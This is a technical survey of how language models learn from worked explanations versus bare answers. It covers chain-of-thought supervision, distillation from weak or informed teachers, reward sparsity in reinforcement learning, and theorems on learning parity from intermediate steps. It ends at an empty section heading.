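# Learning from explanations when the teacher cannot solve the task directly

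## What it means for a teacher to be unable to solve the task

A large language model can learn to solve problems from examples that give only the answer or from examples that also explain how to reach it. Research on learning from explanations studies what the explanation adds. Learning this way is easy when an expert can write out solutions for the model to imitate. It is hard when nobody available can solve the problem unaided, which happens as soon as people want a model to do better than they can, or better than the best model they already have.

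Researchers call the model in training the student, and they call whatever supplies the training signal the teacher. The teacher can be a person, another model, or a second copy of the student.

### One problem, with and without its steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem in which Roger has five tennis balls, buys two more cans of three balls each, and we must find how many he has now. The example can follow the question with just "11", or it can include the steps: Roger started with five, two cans of three make six, five and six make eleven, so the answer is 11.

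Answer supervision shows the student only the final answer to a problem, or rewards it only for that answer. An explanation here means any text that connects a problem to its answer. An explanation written as steps that lead up to the answer is a trace, also known as a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" partly because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. The order mattered in their experiments. They did not train the model, but placed a few worked examples before a new question and let the model continue. When they moved the steps in the examples after the answer, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, did about as well as it did with no steps.

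Steps also make a difference in training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems with human-written solutions, most of them two to eight steps long. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on the written solutions, but only 5.2% after training to give the final answer directly. The first version also wrote out steps during the test and the second did not, so the higher score may reflect what the model learned from the written solutions, or only the benefit of working through steps before answering.

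### How the training signal reaches the student

The plainest way to use a worked solution is imitation: training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of the text. If the text comes from a teacher model, this is distillation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or its probabilities for each next token. The version with probabilities carries more information per token. In on-policy distillation, a common variant, the student writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$, and the teacher's probabilities serve as the target at every position along it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) defines the quantity that training makes small as

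$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and KL is a measure of disagreement that is zero when the two match.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers needs no teacher's text at all. The student makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a key. The reward $r$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, training then scores each attempt against its siblings, by a formula that *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) sets out:

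$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the student tries the tennis-ball problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 11, three times. The mean is 0.375, each correct attempt scores about +1.29, and each wrong one scores about −0.77. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Now suppose the student never gets 11. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and $r_i-\mu$ is 0 for all eight attempts. One failed attempt may have contained a single mistake and another may have been gibberish, but both get the same reward.

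Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability that all the rewards agree as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the student's chance of solving the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, that is under 1% when $p$ is one half and about 92% when $p$ is one in a hundred. They also found that, before training, a student with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One full pass of training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A student with 7 billion parameters started at 41.7% and 79.2%, only slightly lower despite being more than four times the size. They note that an unsolved problem can still change the student, and even make it unlearn things, because the usual objective also contains a term that pulls the student back towards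 its starting point, and that term keeps acting when the reward contributes nothing.

A teacher that rarely solves a problem can still learn from attempting it, unlike one that never does. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that the average update from a problem scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, this factor is about a fifth of its value at 50%, which is small but usable with enough attempts. At 0%, the factor is zero and more attempts do not help. The two cases are hard to distinguish by sampling, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has about a 28% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. The factor is also zero when the model always succeeds. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) first tried reinforcement learning on small models that already solved every problem. Every attempt earned a reward of 1, and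 they saw no change in the models.

A capable teacher avoids these problems by supplying solutions that the student would not have found. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared learning from a teacher with reinforcement learning on the student itself. A student with 32 billion parameters that learned from the outputs of R1, the company's large reasoning model, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. A model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning reached 47.0%, according to the summary of the experiment in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). But R1 could already solve many AIME problems. When a teacher lacks that ability, it matters a good deal in what sense it falls short.

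### Four ways of falling short

The mildest case is a teacher that fails only when it has to answer immediately. Wei and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Their model answers 27 when it responds immediately and 9, the correct number, when it writes out the steps. Over the whole of GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when the examples before the question included steps. Newer models depend on their steps at least as heavily. After Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, finished its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, He and colleagues replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length and forced an answer. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points. Such a model can solve the problems when it is allowed to write out its reasoning, and a student can learn from what it writes.

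A teacher may also fail even with unlimited room to work, yet be able to explain a solution once it is shown one. Suppose a teacher keeps miscounting the keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500. Once told that the answer is 1,392, it can look for a breakdown that gives this total and reject those that don't. The correct breakdown is 9 one-digit numbers at one keystroke each, 90 two-digit numbers at two, and 401 three-digit numbers at three. This is an informed teacher, and the solution it sees is privileged information, available in training but not when the student is tested. The only change to the distillation formula above is that $p_T$ depends on the reference solution as well as on the problem and the student's attempt. The teacher need not be more capable than the student. *Correcting or Continuing?* describes privileged self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student's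 own model given the solution.

A weak teacher is less capable overall than the student and often wrong. Wei and colleagues show answers from two sizes of PaLM to a question about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The model with 62 billion parameters multiplies 4 by 6 and answers 24, while the one with 540 billion converts the feet to 48 inches and gets 8. When it writes out its steps, the smaller model solves 29.9% of GSM8K correctly, so if it wrote solutions for the larger model to learn from, about seven in ten would end in a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues did not test this. The question of weak-to-strong generalization is whether the larger model could outperform its teacher.

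Last, a teacher may have no solution, its own or anyone else's, and be able to offer only easier, related problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard calculus question. A model that cannot answer it may still have been trained on enough calculus to write exercises on the chain rule, the rule for differentiating one function inside another. The teacher gives the student these stepping-stone problems instead of an explanation of the hard question. The student solves some and misses others, so the rewards begin to differ, which gives reinforcement learning a signal to learn from.

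A model can fall short in more than one of these ways, and which descriptions fit depends on the information it is given and the model it is teaching. If the smaller PaLM is told that the answer to the wire problem is 8, it may well take the feet and inches into account, which would make it an informed teacher as well as a weak one. If it teaches a model a tenth of its size, it no longer counts as weak, even though it makes the same mistakes.

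### Weak, noisy and unverifiable supervision

Weak, noisy and unverifiable supervision are easily confused. Supervision is weak when the teacher is less capable than the student. It is noisy when some of its answers or steps are wrong, whoever wrote them. It is unverifiable when nobody involved can check whether it is right.

A weak teacher can still be right on a given item. The smaller PaLM solves 29.9% of GSM8K problems, and anyone with the answer key could keep those items and discard the rest, leaving weak supervision with no wrong answers. Supervision from a strong teacher can also be noisy. GSM8K's problems were written by people for whom they should have been easy, since a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them, but Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% still contained errors serious enough to break the problem after quality control.

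Noise in the steps is harder to catch than noise in the answers. Suppose a trace adds two cans and three balls to get six, then adds six and five to get eleven. The final answer is correct, so the trace passes the check, and the student learns the bad step along with the good one. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found two that reached the right answer by coincidence. That rate is low, but the problems were short and the sample was small.

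To illustrate the unverifiable case, suppose Roger was a real boy in 1926 and the question is how many tennis balls were in his cupboard one afternoon. Nobody counted, and no record survives. "Eleven" may be exactly right, and a careful historian may have good reasons for it, but there is no key for a program to compare it with. Whether a task is unverifiable depends largely on who counts as involved. Sundaram and colleagues had no automatic way to check the answers that their teacher attached to its exercises, and the exercises helped even when most of those answers were wrong. A mathematician could have marked them, so the supervision was noisy and unchecked, which is a milder condition than being impossible for anyone to check.

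### What a student could gain, and from whom

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) formalizes the comparison between learning from answers and learning from traces. A process produces $T$ tokens from an input $x$, and the last token is the answer. Under answer supervision, the student sees $x$ and the last token. Under trace supervision, it sees $x$ and all $T$ tokens. In both cases, the student is tested on predicting the last token for a new $x$. The first question is whether explanations can teach a student something that answers do not.

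He and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on several tasks, including one equivalent to adding eight numbers on a clock face with 60 positions. Networks trained only on the final answer did no better than chance after about 1.5 million examples, when training ended. Networks that also had the running total as a target at every position in the sequence learned the task, and at test they answered in a single pass without writing out steps. So a network of that kind could do the task, but training on final answers alone had failed to teach it. This is a toy experiment, and with more training, final answers alone might be enough.

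The running totals in that experiment were all correct. The traces in Hanneke and colleagues' theory are also correct, and they come from the process the student has to learn. A teacher that can solve the problem once it writes out its steps could supply intermediate steps of nearly this quality. A teacher that has to see the solution first, is often wrong, or can only set easier exercises supplies less. The second question is how much a teacher has to know before its help is useful.

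## Why steps can be learnable when answers are not

Small networks learned to add numbers on a clock face from running totals but not from final answers. That task is closely related to one that theorists can analyse exactly. In this second task, each string has 20 bits, each 0 or 1 at random, and someone has secretly chosen 10 of the 20 positions. The answer, called the parity of the ten bits, is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of 1s and 0 if they hold an even number. The student sees strings with their answers and must predict the answer for a new string, so in effect it has to find the secret positions.

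There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 positions out of 20. Suppose the student has nine of the ten secret positions right but has picked position 7 instead of position 12. Its answer is correct when bits 7 and 12 are equal and wrong when they differ, so it is correct on exactly half of all strings. Every other wrong choice of ten positions is also correct on exactly half, even one that contains no secret positions. The student therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether one wrong guess is closer than another.

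Suppose the teacher also provides a trace that gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all ten. Each newly added bit is a 1 if the parity changed from the previous entry and a 0 if it didn't. The student can therefore work out the value of each secret bit in every example, and only has to find which of the 20 positions always has that value. It can do this separately for each bit, so ten searches among at most 20 candidates each replace one search among 184,756. A computer could do either, but with 100 secret positions out of 200, the student would need 100 searches among at most 200 candidates each if it had the trace, compared with one search among about $9\times10^{58}$ if it had only the answers.

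### Enough information, but almost no gradient

For parity, the extra information in the trace is only a small part of why it helps. Each new string with its answer rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. About 20 strings are usually enough to leave only the right one, and after 25 the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 1%. With traces, 15 strings give the same confidence, but a difference of ten examples does not explain why a student given traces learns and one given only answers never does.

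A task is statistically hard if the student needs more examples than anyone can supply, and computationally hard if the examples determine the answer but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation. Parity is statistically easy, and without noise it is also computationally easy with the right method. Each example is an equation with 20 unknowns, one per position, in arithmetic that only keeps track of odd and even. Gaussian elimination, the school method of combining equations until the unknowns drop out, solves the system quickly once there are 20 independent equations. A few wrong answers make this method fail because combining equations spreads the errors. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that researchers believe no efficient method can learn parity from noisy answers, but nobody has proved this.

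Neural networks do not learn by Gaussian elimination. They learn by following a gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters would reduce its average error fastest. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much this direction depends on which positions are secret. They proved that if the possible target functions are uncorrelated with one another, as parities are, then

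$$\mathrm{Var}\le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|}$$

where the variance measures how much the gradient changes when the secret changes, $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of possible targets, and $G$ limits how sharply the network's output responds to its parameters. With 184,756 possible targets, the gradient typically differs from its average over all secrets by at most about 1/430 of $G$. With 100 secret positions out of 200, the limit is about $3\times10^{-30}$ of $G$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The student gets almost the same instructions whatever the secret is.

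The bound holds for every architecture, so a bigger network would not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network large enough to represent every possible parity, but at around 30 bits it made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time. They add that the difficulty comes from the random choice of positions, since a suitable network can solve the task if its designer knows in advance which bits count.

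This does not prove that ordinary training must fail, because the theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all possible strings, while real training uses gradients from small batches of particular strings. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) mentions proofs that training on single examples can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from a complex, non-random setting of its parameters. Ordinary training starts from random parameters, and there is both experimental and theoretical evidence that it fails in that case.

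### What changes when the student sees the steps

It takes a separate proof to show that steps succeed where answers fail. Wies and colleagues gave one, which they describe as the first positive result of its kind. In their version of the task, half of the bits in a string of length $d$ are secret, and the trace combines them in pairs until one parity is left. If 16 bits out of 32 are secret, the teacher first gives the parities of eight pairs, then combines these into four parities, then two, then the answer, for 15 labels in all. The student is a simple recurrent network, which reads the string one symbol at a time and then predicts the labels in order.

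Their theorem says how many training updates are enough for an average error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out minor factors, the number is

$$n > \left(\frac{\phi+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\phi$ measures how complicated the individual steps are. It grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of earlier symbols on which any one step depends. Each label in the tournament depends on two earlier symbols, however long the string is. If the student has to jump straight to the answer, that one step depends on $d/2$ symbols, and the guarantee becomes exponentially expensive.

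At test time, the student builds on its own labels instead of the teacher's, so its mistakes can add up. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each label. If each of the 15 labels is wrong one time in a thousand, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

They also trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It was the size of BERT-base, an early language model from Google. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate labels, but learned nothing about it in more than two million training steps without them. He and colleagues found a similar gap on parity with small transformers. Those trained to give the final answer immediately reached 66% accuracy at a length of 8 bits and 50%, which is chance, at greater lengths. Those trained on the intermediate steps scored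 100% at every length from 8 to 256 bits.

The steps don't have to be written text. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks a set of small images, each containing one slanted line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. Some networks trained only on the final answer, while others also trained on the slope of each line. The networks trained on slopes did better, even though they had 2,500 training steps and the others had 20,000. Their advantage grew rapidly with the number of images, until the answer-only networks made no progress at all.

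Wies and colleagues extend their result from parity to any function that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A circuit of simple logic gates of manageable size can compute any such function, and a trace can list the output of each gate in order. Each entry then depends on only a few earlier ones, so the same theorem applies, and the student can learn the function from enough traces.

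The negative result is also stronger here than for parity. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time learner to learn from answers alone, even one that does not use gradients. A cipher, for example, is quick to compute with the key, but a student who could learn to predict its outputs from examples alone would have broken it. A trace that lists every gate reveals the internal computation that the cipher is meant to hide.

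The theorem requires a teacher to give a correct label for every gate, but human explanations leave out most of their steps. For parity, the number of labels in the proof grows in proportion to the length of the string. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of labels could give a similar advantage.

### How many examples a trace is worth

Traces for parity greatly reduce the search needed to learn it, but they barely reduce the number of examples needed. In other tasks, traces greatly reduce both. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures the reduction in examples by how easily a trace exposes a wrong hypothesis.

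Suppose a wrong procedure gives the right answer on 99% of inputs but follows the right steps on only 10%. A student that sees only answers will need about a hundred examples to find one that exposes the mistake, while a student that sees traces of the steps will usually need one or two. The procedure's end-to-end risk, the chance that its answer is wrong, is 1%. Its trace risk, the chance that its answer or any part of its trace is wrong, is 90%. Students train to reduce trace risk but are tested on end-to-end risk. Earlier theory mostly handled this mismatch by noting that end-to-end risk can never exceed trace risk, so a student that gets the trace right must also get the answer right. For a finite set of hypotheses, however, this bound gives no saving in examples over learning from answers.

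Altabaa and colleagues compare the two risks directly. Let $h_\star$ be the true procedure and $\mathcal H$ the set of procedures that the student considers. They define the chain-of-thought information as

$$\mathcal I(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h}\;-\log \Pr_x\big[\,h\text{ and }h_\star\text{ give the same trace and the same answer on }x\,\big]$$

where $h$ ranges over the procedures in $\mathcal H$ whose answers are wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The quantity is large if every procedure with bad answers also gives itself away in its trace. A student that picks any procedure consistent with all the traces it has seen will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have an end-to-end risk of at most $\varepsilon$ after

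$$m=\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(1/\delta)}{\mathcal I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. For answers alone, the standard bound has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$, so the ratio of the two says roughly how many answers one trace is worth. If the traces are correct and the true procedure is among those the student considers, the ratio is never below one. They also prove a lower bound: with fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ examples, there is at least a probability $\delta$ that some bad procedure still fits everything the student has seen.

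How much traces reduce the number of examples needed varies widely. In one simulation, the task was to learn a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a few states, and the trace listed the states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that traces would cut the number of examples about 600-fold, and the measured saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the trace. In a second simulation, where each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted saving was about sixfold and the measured saving about fivefold. Traces that are unrelated to the answers do not reduce the number of examples needed.

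For the parity task, the definition gives $\log 2$. The rival procedure that is hardest to rule out swaps one secret position for a neighbouring one. Its whole trace is correct whenever those two bits are equal, which is half the time. Its answer alone is also correct half the time, so the trace adds nothing by this worst-case measure. Yet the trace turns an infeasible search into an easy one. The measure does not reflect this because it counts examples and ignores computing time. In the simulations, the student found every procedure that fitted the data and picked one at random, which is possible only when the set of procedures is small enough to search.

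Hanneke and colleagues proved that with traces, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps $T$. With answers alone, it can grow at almost any rate, from not at all to in proportion to $T$, depending on the kind of process. Intuitively, a longer chain is harder to learn, but its trace also gives the learner more to learn from, since each of the $T$ tokens is a separate next-token prediction. The proof applies only if the rule for the next token comes from a class of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension), the vocabulary is finite, and each problem has one correct answer. They note that theorem proving does not meet the last condition, since one statement may have many valid proofs.

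A rule can be computationally hard to learn from answers even when a modest number of answers is enough to determine it. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers a student learning a rule that produces each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous $d$ bits. The number of answers that is enough to determine the rule grows only with $d^2$. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient student can find the rule from those answers, although an efficient student can find it from the full traces.

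### When checked answers are enough

Reinforcement learning from checked answers never shows the student a correct step, but the student writes its own steps and might still learn to write correct ones. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when this happens. In their model, the student starts with a fixed set of skills, such as adding two digits or copying a symbol. At each step it selects a skill, which writes the next token. Training changes only how likely the student is to select each skill at each step.

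They define a task-advantage ratio for each skill at each step:

$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(\text{the final answer passes}\mid\text{the student selects the skill})}{\Pr(\text{the final answer passes}\mid\text{it does not})}$$

If attempts pass 60% of the time with the skill and 40% without it, the ratio $\rho$ is 1.5. The average training update is proportional to $1-1/\rho$, so training reinforces skills with a ratio above one and suppresses those with a ratio below one. The formula does not include whether a step is correct, so training reinforces a correct step only if that step makes the final answer more likely to pass.

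For parity, a correct step hardly raises the chance of passing. Suppose the student goes through the string and decides for each bit whether to count it, at first by tossing a coin. Almost every attempt uses a wrong set of positions, and such attempts pass half the time by luck. A correct decision about one bit matters only if all the other decisions are correct too. For 20 bits, it raises the chance of passing from 50% to about 50.0001%, a ratio of $1 + 1/2^{19}$. Unlike a student that fails every attempt, this one has plenty of successes and failures to compare, but it can learn almost nothing from them about which of its decisions were right.

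In many problems, an attempt with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. Suppose each wrong step leaves an 80% chance of recovering. An attempt that gets a given step right is then 1.25 times as likely to pass as one that gets it wrong, regardless of the other steps. Barzilai and colleagues prove that if every correct step has such an advantage and every wrong step a disadvantage, the student learns the whole chain without needing an explanation, and the number of updates grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. The researchers argue that language models usually work under such conditions, because wrong steps tend to lower the chance of a right answer without ruling it out.

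However, the proof has the student retry each problem until an answer passes, and it counts only updates, not attempts. If the student gets each step right half the time and has an 80% chance of recovering from each mistake, about 12% of its attempts at a 20-step problem pass. For a 100-step problem, about one in 38,000 passes. A long chain can therefore have a sizable advantage at every step and still produce too few successes to learn from. The student may then need an explanation or an easier problem to get started.

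Even with frequent successes, the student can learn the wrong thing. In an example from the same paper, the student writes two digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes on half of the problems, and mixing the digits always fails. Let $p$ be the student's initial chance of writing a 1 at each step. If it starts with a 1, it passes with probability $p$, and if it starts with a 2, it passes with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $2p/(1-p)$, which is above one only if $p$ is above one third. A student that starts above one third ends up passing every time, while one that starts below it learns to write 2 twice and passes only half the time. A single worked solution would show the second student that the correct digit is 1.

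### What the theorems need from the steps

The steps in a trace must be easy to learn as well as correct. A teacher could write a parity trace that copies out all 20 bits, one at a time, and then gives the answer. Every step would be correct, but the last one would be as hard to learn as the original task. The theorem by Wies and colleagues covers only traces in which every step is small.

The steps also have to be consistent. Joshi and colleagues study traces from two sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Suppose one source explains some problems, the other explains the rest, and each trace is labeled with its source. The student can learn to imitate each source on the problems it explained. But a new problem comes without a label, and an imitation of one source may fail on problems of the kind the other explained. Joshi and colleagues prove that finding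 the right answers can then be as hard as breaking a cryptographic system, even though traces from either source alone would make the task easy. The student can avoid this difficulty if it is allowed two answers and scored on the better one, or if it can choose which source to request traces from. This is a worst case, but large collections of worked mathematics do mix styles. MathInstruct, which Joshi and colleagues mention, combines 13 sets of solutions, some in plain language and some as computer programs.

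Altabaa and colleagues describe another way traces can do harm. A student may be able to represent a procedure that gives all the right answers, but none that reproduces the teacher's steps. If it matches the traces as closely as it can, it may have no guarantee of getting the answers right, and it would do better to ignore the traces. Steps that contain mistakes cause other problems, which experiments on damaged explanations examine more directly.

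Readers can also easily overestimate how often a student needs steps. The negative theorems prove that some functions are unlearnable from answers, but that is little evidence about any particular task. The positive theorems can be misread too. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error for the parity of a whole string. The bound grows exponentially with the string's length if the student answers directly, but only linearly if it writes steps. A large upper bound does not show that the student will fail, because the actual error could be much smaller.

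Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that a transformer could learn a task that looked as hopeless as parity. They took a graph in which many long arms spread out from one centre, and trained the transformer from scratch to memorize the links between neighbouring points. They also showed it the full paths from the centre to the tips of some of the arms. Then they gave it the tip of an arm whose path it had not seen and asked for the path. To choose the right arm at the centre, the model seemingly has to trace the links all the way back from the tip. Without supervision for each link, they expected the time needed to learn this to grow exponentially with the length of the arm. The model succeeded even on very large graphs. Its internal representations of the points reflected how far apart they were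 in the graph, which turned a long chain of lookups into something more like a single comparison. The evidence comes from artificial tasks, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues cannot fully explain why such representations form. But it shows that the number of steps in a task is not enough to tell whether a student needs to see them. Wies and colleagues likewise say that it is unclear which tasks require decomposition.

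Most of these results also concern students trained from scratch. A pretrained language model may need only a prompt to use what it has learned, because its training data already included many worked solutions.

The theorems about traces assume a teacher that can carry out the whole procedure, which in the parity task means knowing the secret positions. A teacher that doesn't know them can still learn the answer for a particular string, but this hardly helps it write the steps. If the answer is 1, typically about half of the 184,756 possible choices of positions give an odd count, and each of these produces a trace that ends in the right answer. An answer with many possible values, such as the total of 1,392 in the keystroke problem, rules out far more wrong explanations.

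## Whether the student must write out the steps when tested

A teacher that can solve a problem only by writing out the steps can pass those steps on to a student. Whether the student must also write them depends on how the steps helped. Writing them lets the student record one result and use it to work out the next, a benefit that disappears if the student has to answer immediately. But learning to predict an explanation may also change how the student represents the problem internally, and this change can remain when the student answers without writing the steps. Cobbe and colleagues' comparison of written solutions with bare answers could not separate the two effects.

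### Agents that get no explanation at test

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) isolated the second effect with agents that could not use an explanation as working space. Each agent learned by reinforcement learning to move around a simulated room with four objects and pick the odd one out. One object was unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one. In every other respect the features came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects to find which difference mattered. The task had a 2D version and a 3D version in which the agent saw only part of the room at a time and often had to compare objects from memory.

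During training, a program supplied two kinds of explanation. It described the relevant properties of each object the agent faced, and after the agent chose, it named the features that made the choice right or wrong. The agent began with no knowledge of language and had to predict these sentences through a separate output. Its predictions did not feed back into its decisions, and it received no explanations when tested. Any benefit therefore had to come from changes to the parts of the network used for both predictions and decisions.

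In 2D, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, against 61.9% for agents trained without them. In 3D the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and guessing among the four objects would give 25%. Without explanations, the 2D agents learned to use the easy features (position and, in part, color) but hardly learned shape or texture. When only position and color ever mattered, explanations made no difference.

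Explanations also influenced which feature the agents learned to use when the rewards favored none. In another experiment, the correct object in training was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could find it by any of the three. At test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by color 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. When the explanations in training mentioned only one feature, agents chose by that feature 95.5% of the time for color, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture.

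The hardest task required the agents to run experiments. Each episode had four trials, and only one feature earned a reward throughout, but the agent did not know which. In the first three trials, it could use a "magic wand" to change the color, shape or texture of one object, create an odd one out, and see whether picking it earned a reward. In the fourth trial, the reward was ten times as large and the wand did not work. The explanations in training identified the rewarded feature, but at test the agent had to discover it from its experiments. Agents trained with explanations got the final trial right 96.9% of the time on easy episodes and 90.5% on hard ones. Agents trained on reward alone stayed at about 24% on both.

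Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls to find out what made the difference. Giving the agents the explanations as input did not help, and it reduced the benefit of predicting them, presumably because an agent could then copy the sentence without learning how the task worked. Predicting explanations drawn at random from other situations was useless, so an extra prediction task is not enough by itself. Having the agent reconstruct the image it saw was not enough either, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done led to slower learning in the basic task and no learning in the task with experiments.

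These results come from variations on one kind of task, with two to five training runs in each condition, and from a program that had complete information about each room. Lampinen and colleagues say that with enough data, agents could learn most of the tasks without explanations.

### The explanation as a second target

The same approach works for language models. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had the largest PaLM model write explanations for training examples, and used them to train T5, a much smaller Google model with 220 million parameters. A prefix on each input determined whether the student had to produce the answer or the explanation, and training reduced the sum of the two losses:

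$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rationale}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. At test, the student got only the prefix for the answer.

On ANLI, a set of questions about whether one text follows from another, students trained on answers alone scored 43.6%, and those trained with the explanation as a second target scored 49.6%. A student trained to write the explanation and then the answer scored 43.5%, no better than with answers alone. On three other datasets, students with the second target scored one to three points higher than those trained on answers alone, and also beat those that wrote the explanation first. Hsieh and colleagues did not establish why writing the explanation first did worse. A small student may write a poor explanation and then follow it to a wrong answer, which cannot happen if it answers directly.

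The drawback is that the student's explanation plays no part in producing its answer, so nothing in the design makes the explanation reflect how the student decided. *SCOTT* (2023) trains students to write the explanation first for this reason. When the student stops writing its steps, people can no longer check its answers by reading its reasoning.

### Before the answer or after it

An explanation that comes after the answer cannot help to compute that answer. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, compared explanations placed before and after the answer in an artificial world with 30 objects and 10 functions that each turned one object into another. They trained language models with 14 million to 85 million parameters on text that random programs had generated about this world. Then, without further training, they gave the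 models up to 14 examples in the prompt of a new task, which was to apply two functions in a row.

If the functions used familiar facts instead of abstract symbols, one might turn a country into its capital and the other a city into its river. An example without an explanation would be "France Seine". An example with the intermediate step before the answer would be "France Paris Seine", and one with the step after the answer would be "France Seine Paris".

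Even the smallest model could do the task when the step came before the answer, but only large models benefited when it came after, and they benefited less. Hahn and Goyal also tried two functions that had never appeared in the same training document. Even the largest model failed without the intermediate step. Large models succeeded when the step came after the answer, and the smallest did too when it came before. The order mattered in the same way for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, when it had to combine operations such as reversing a ten-letter string and swapping its first and last letters.

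To explain the difference, Hahn and Goyal proved that an ideal predictor, given prompts with more and more examples, makes a total number of errors of at most the order of

$$R_n+D$$

where $D$ is the length of a description of the function the predictor has to infer, and $R_n$ is the extra cost of describing its repetition over $n$ examples. If the step comes first, the predictor can infer one function at a time, and $D$ covers only that function. If the step comes last, $D$ covers both functions together, because the predictor has to give the answer before anything else. The ideal predictor has unlimited capacity, so the bound leaves out the difficulty of computing two functions in a single pass. That difficulty may be a large part of why the small models failed.

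Training can reverse the ranking. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found that students did better after training on examples with the explanation after the answer than before it. These students could stop once they had answered, so their gain did not come from extra computation. When such examples appear in a prompt, they can only help the model recognize the task, because its parameters stay fixed, but training on them changes the parameters, as it did for Lampinen and colleagues' agents. A student can therefore benefit from explanations without writing them when tested, if it can do the remaining computation in a single pass.

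### Taking the steps away gradually

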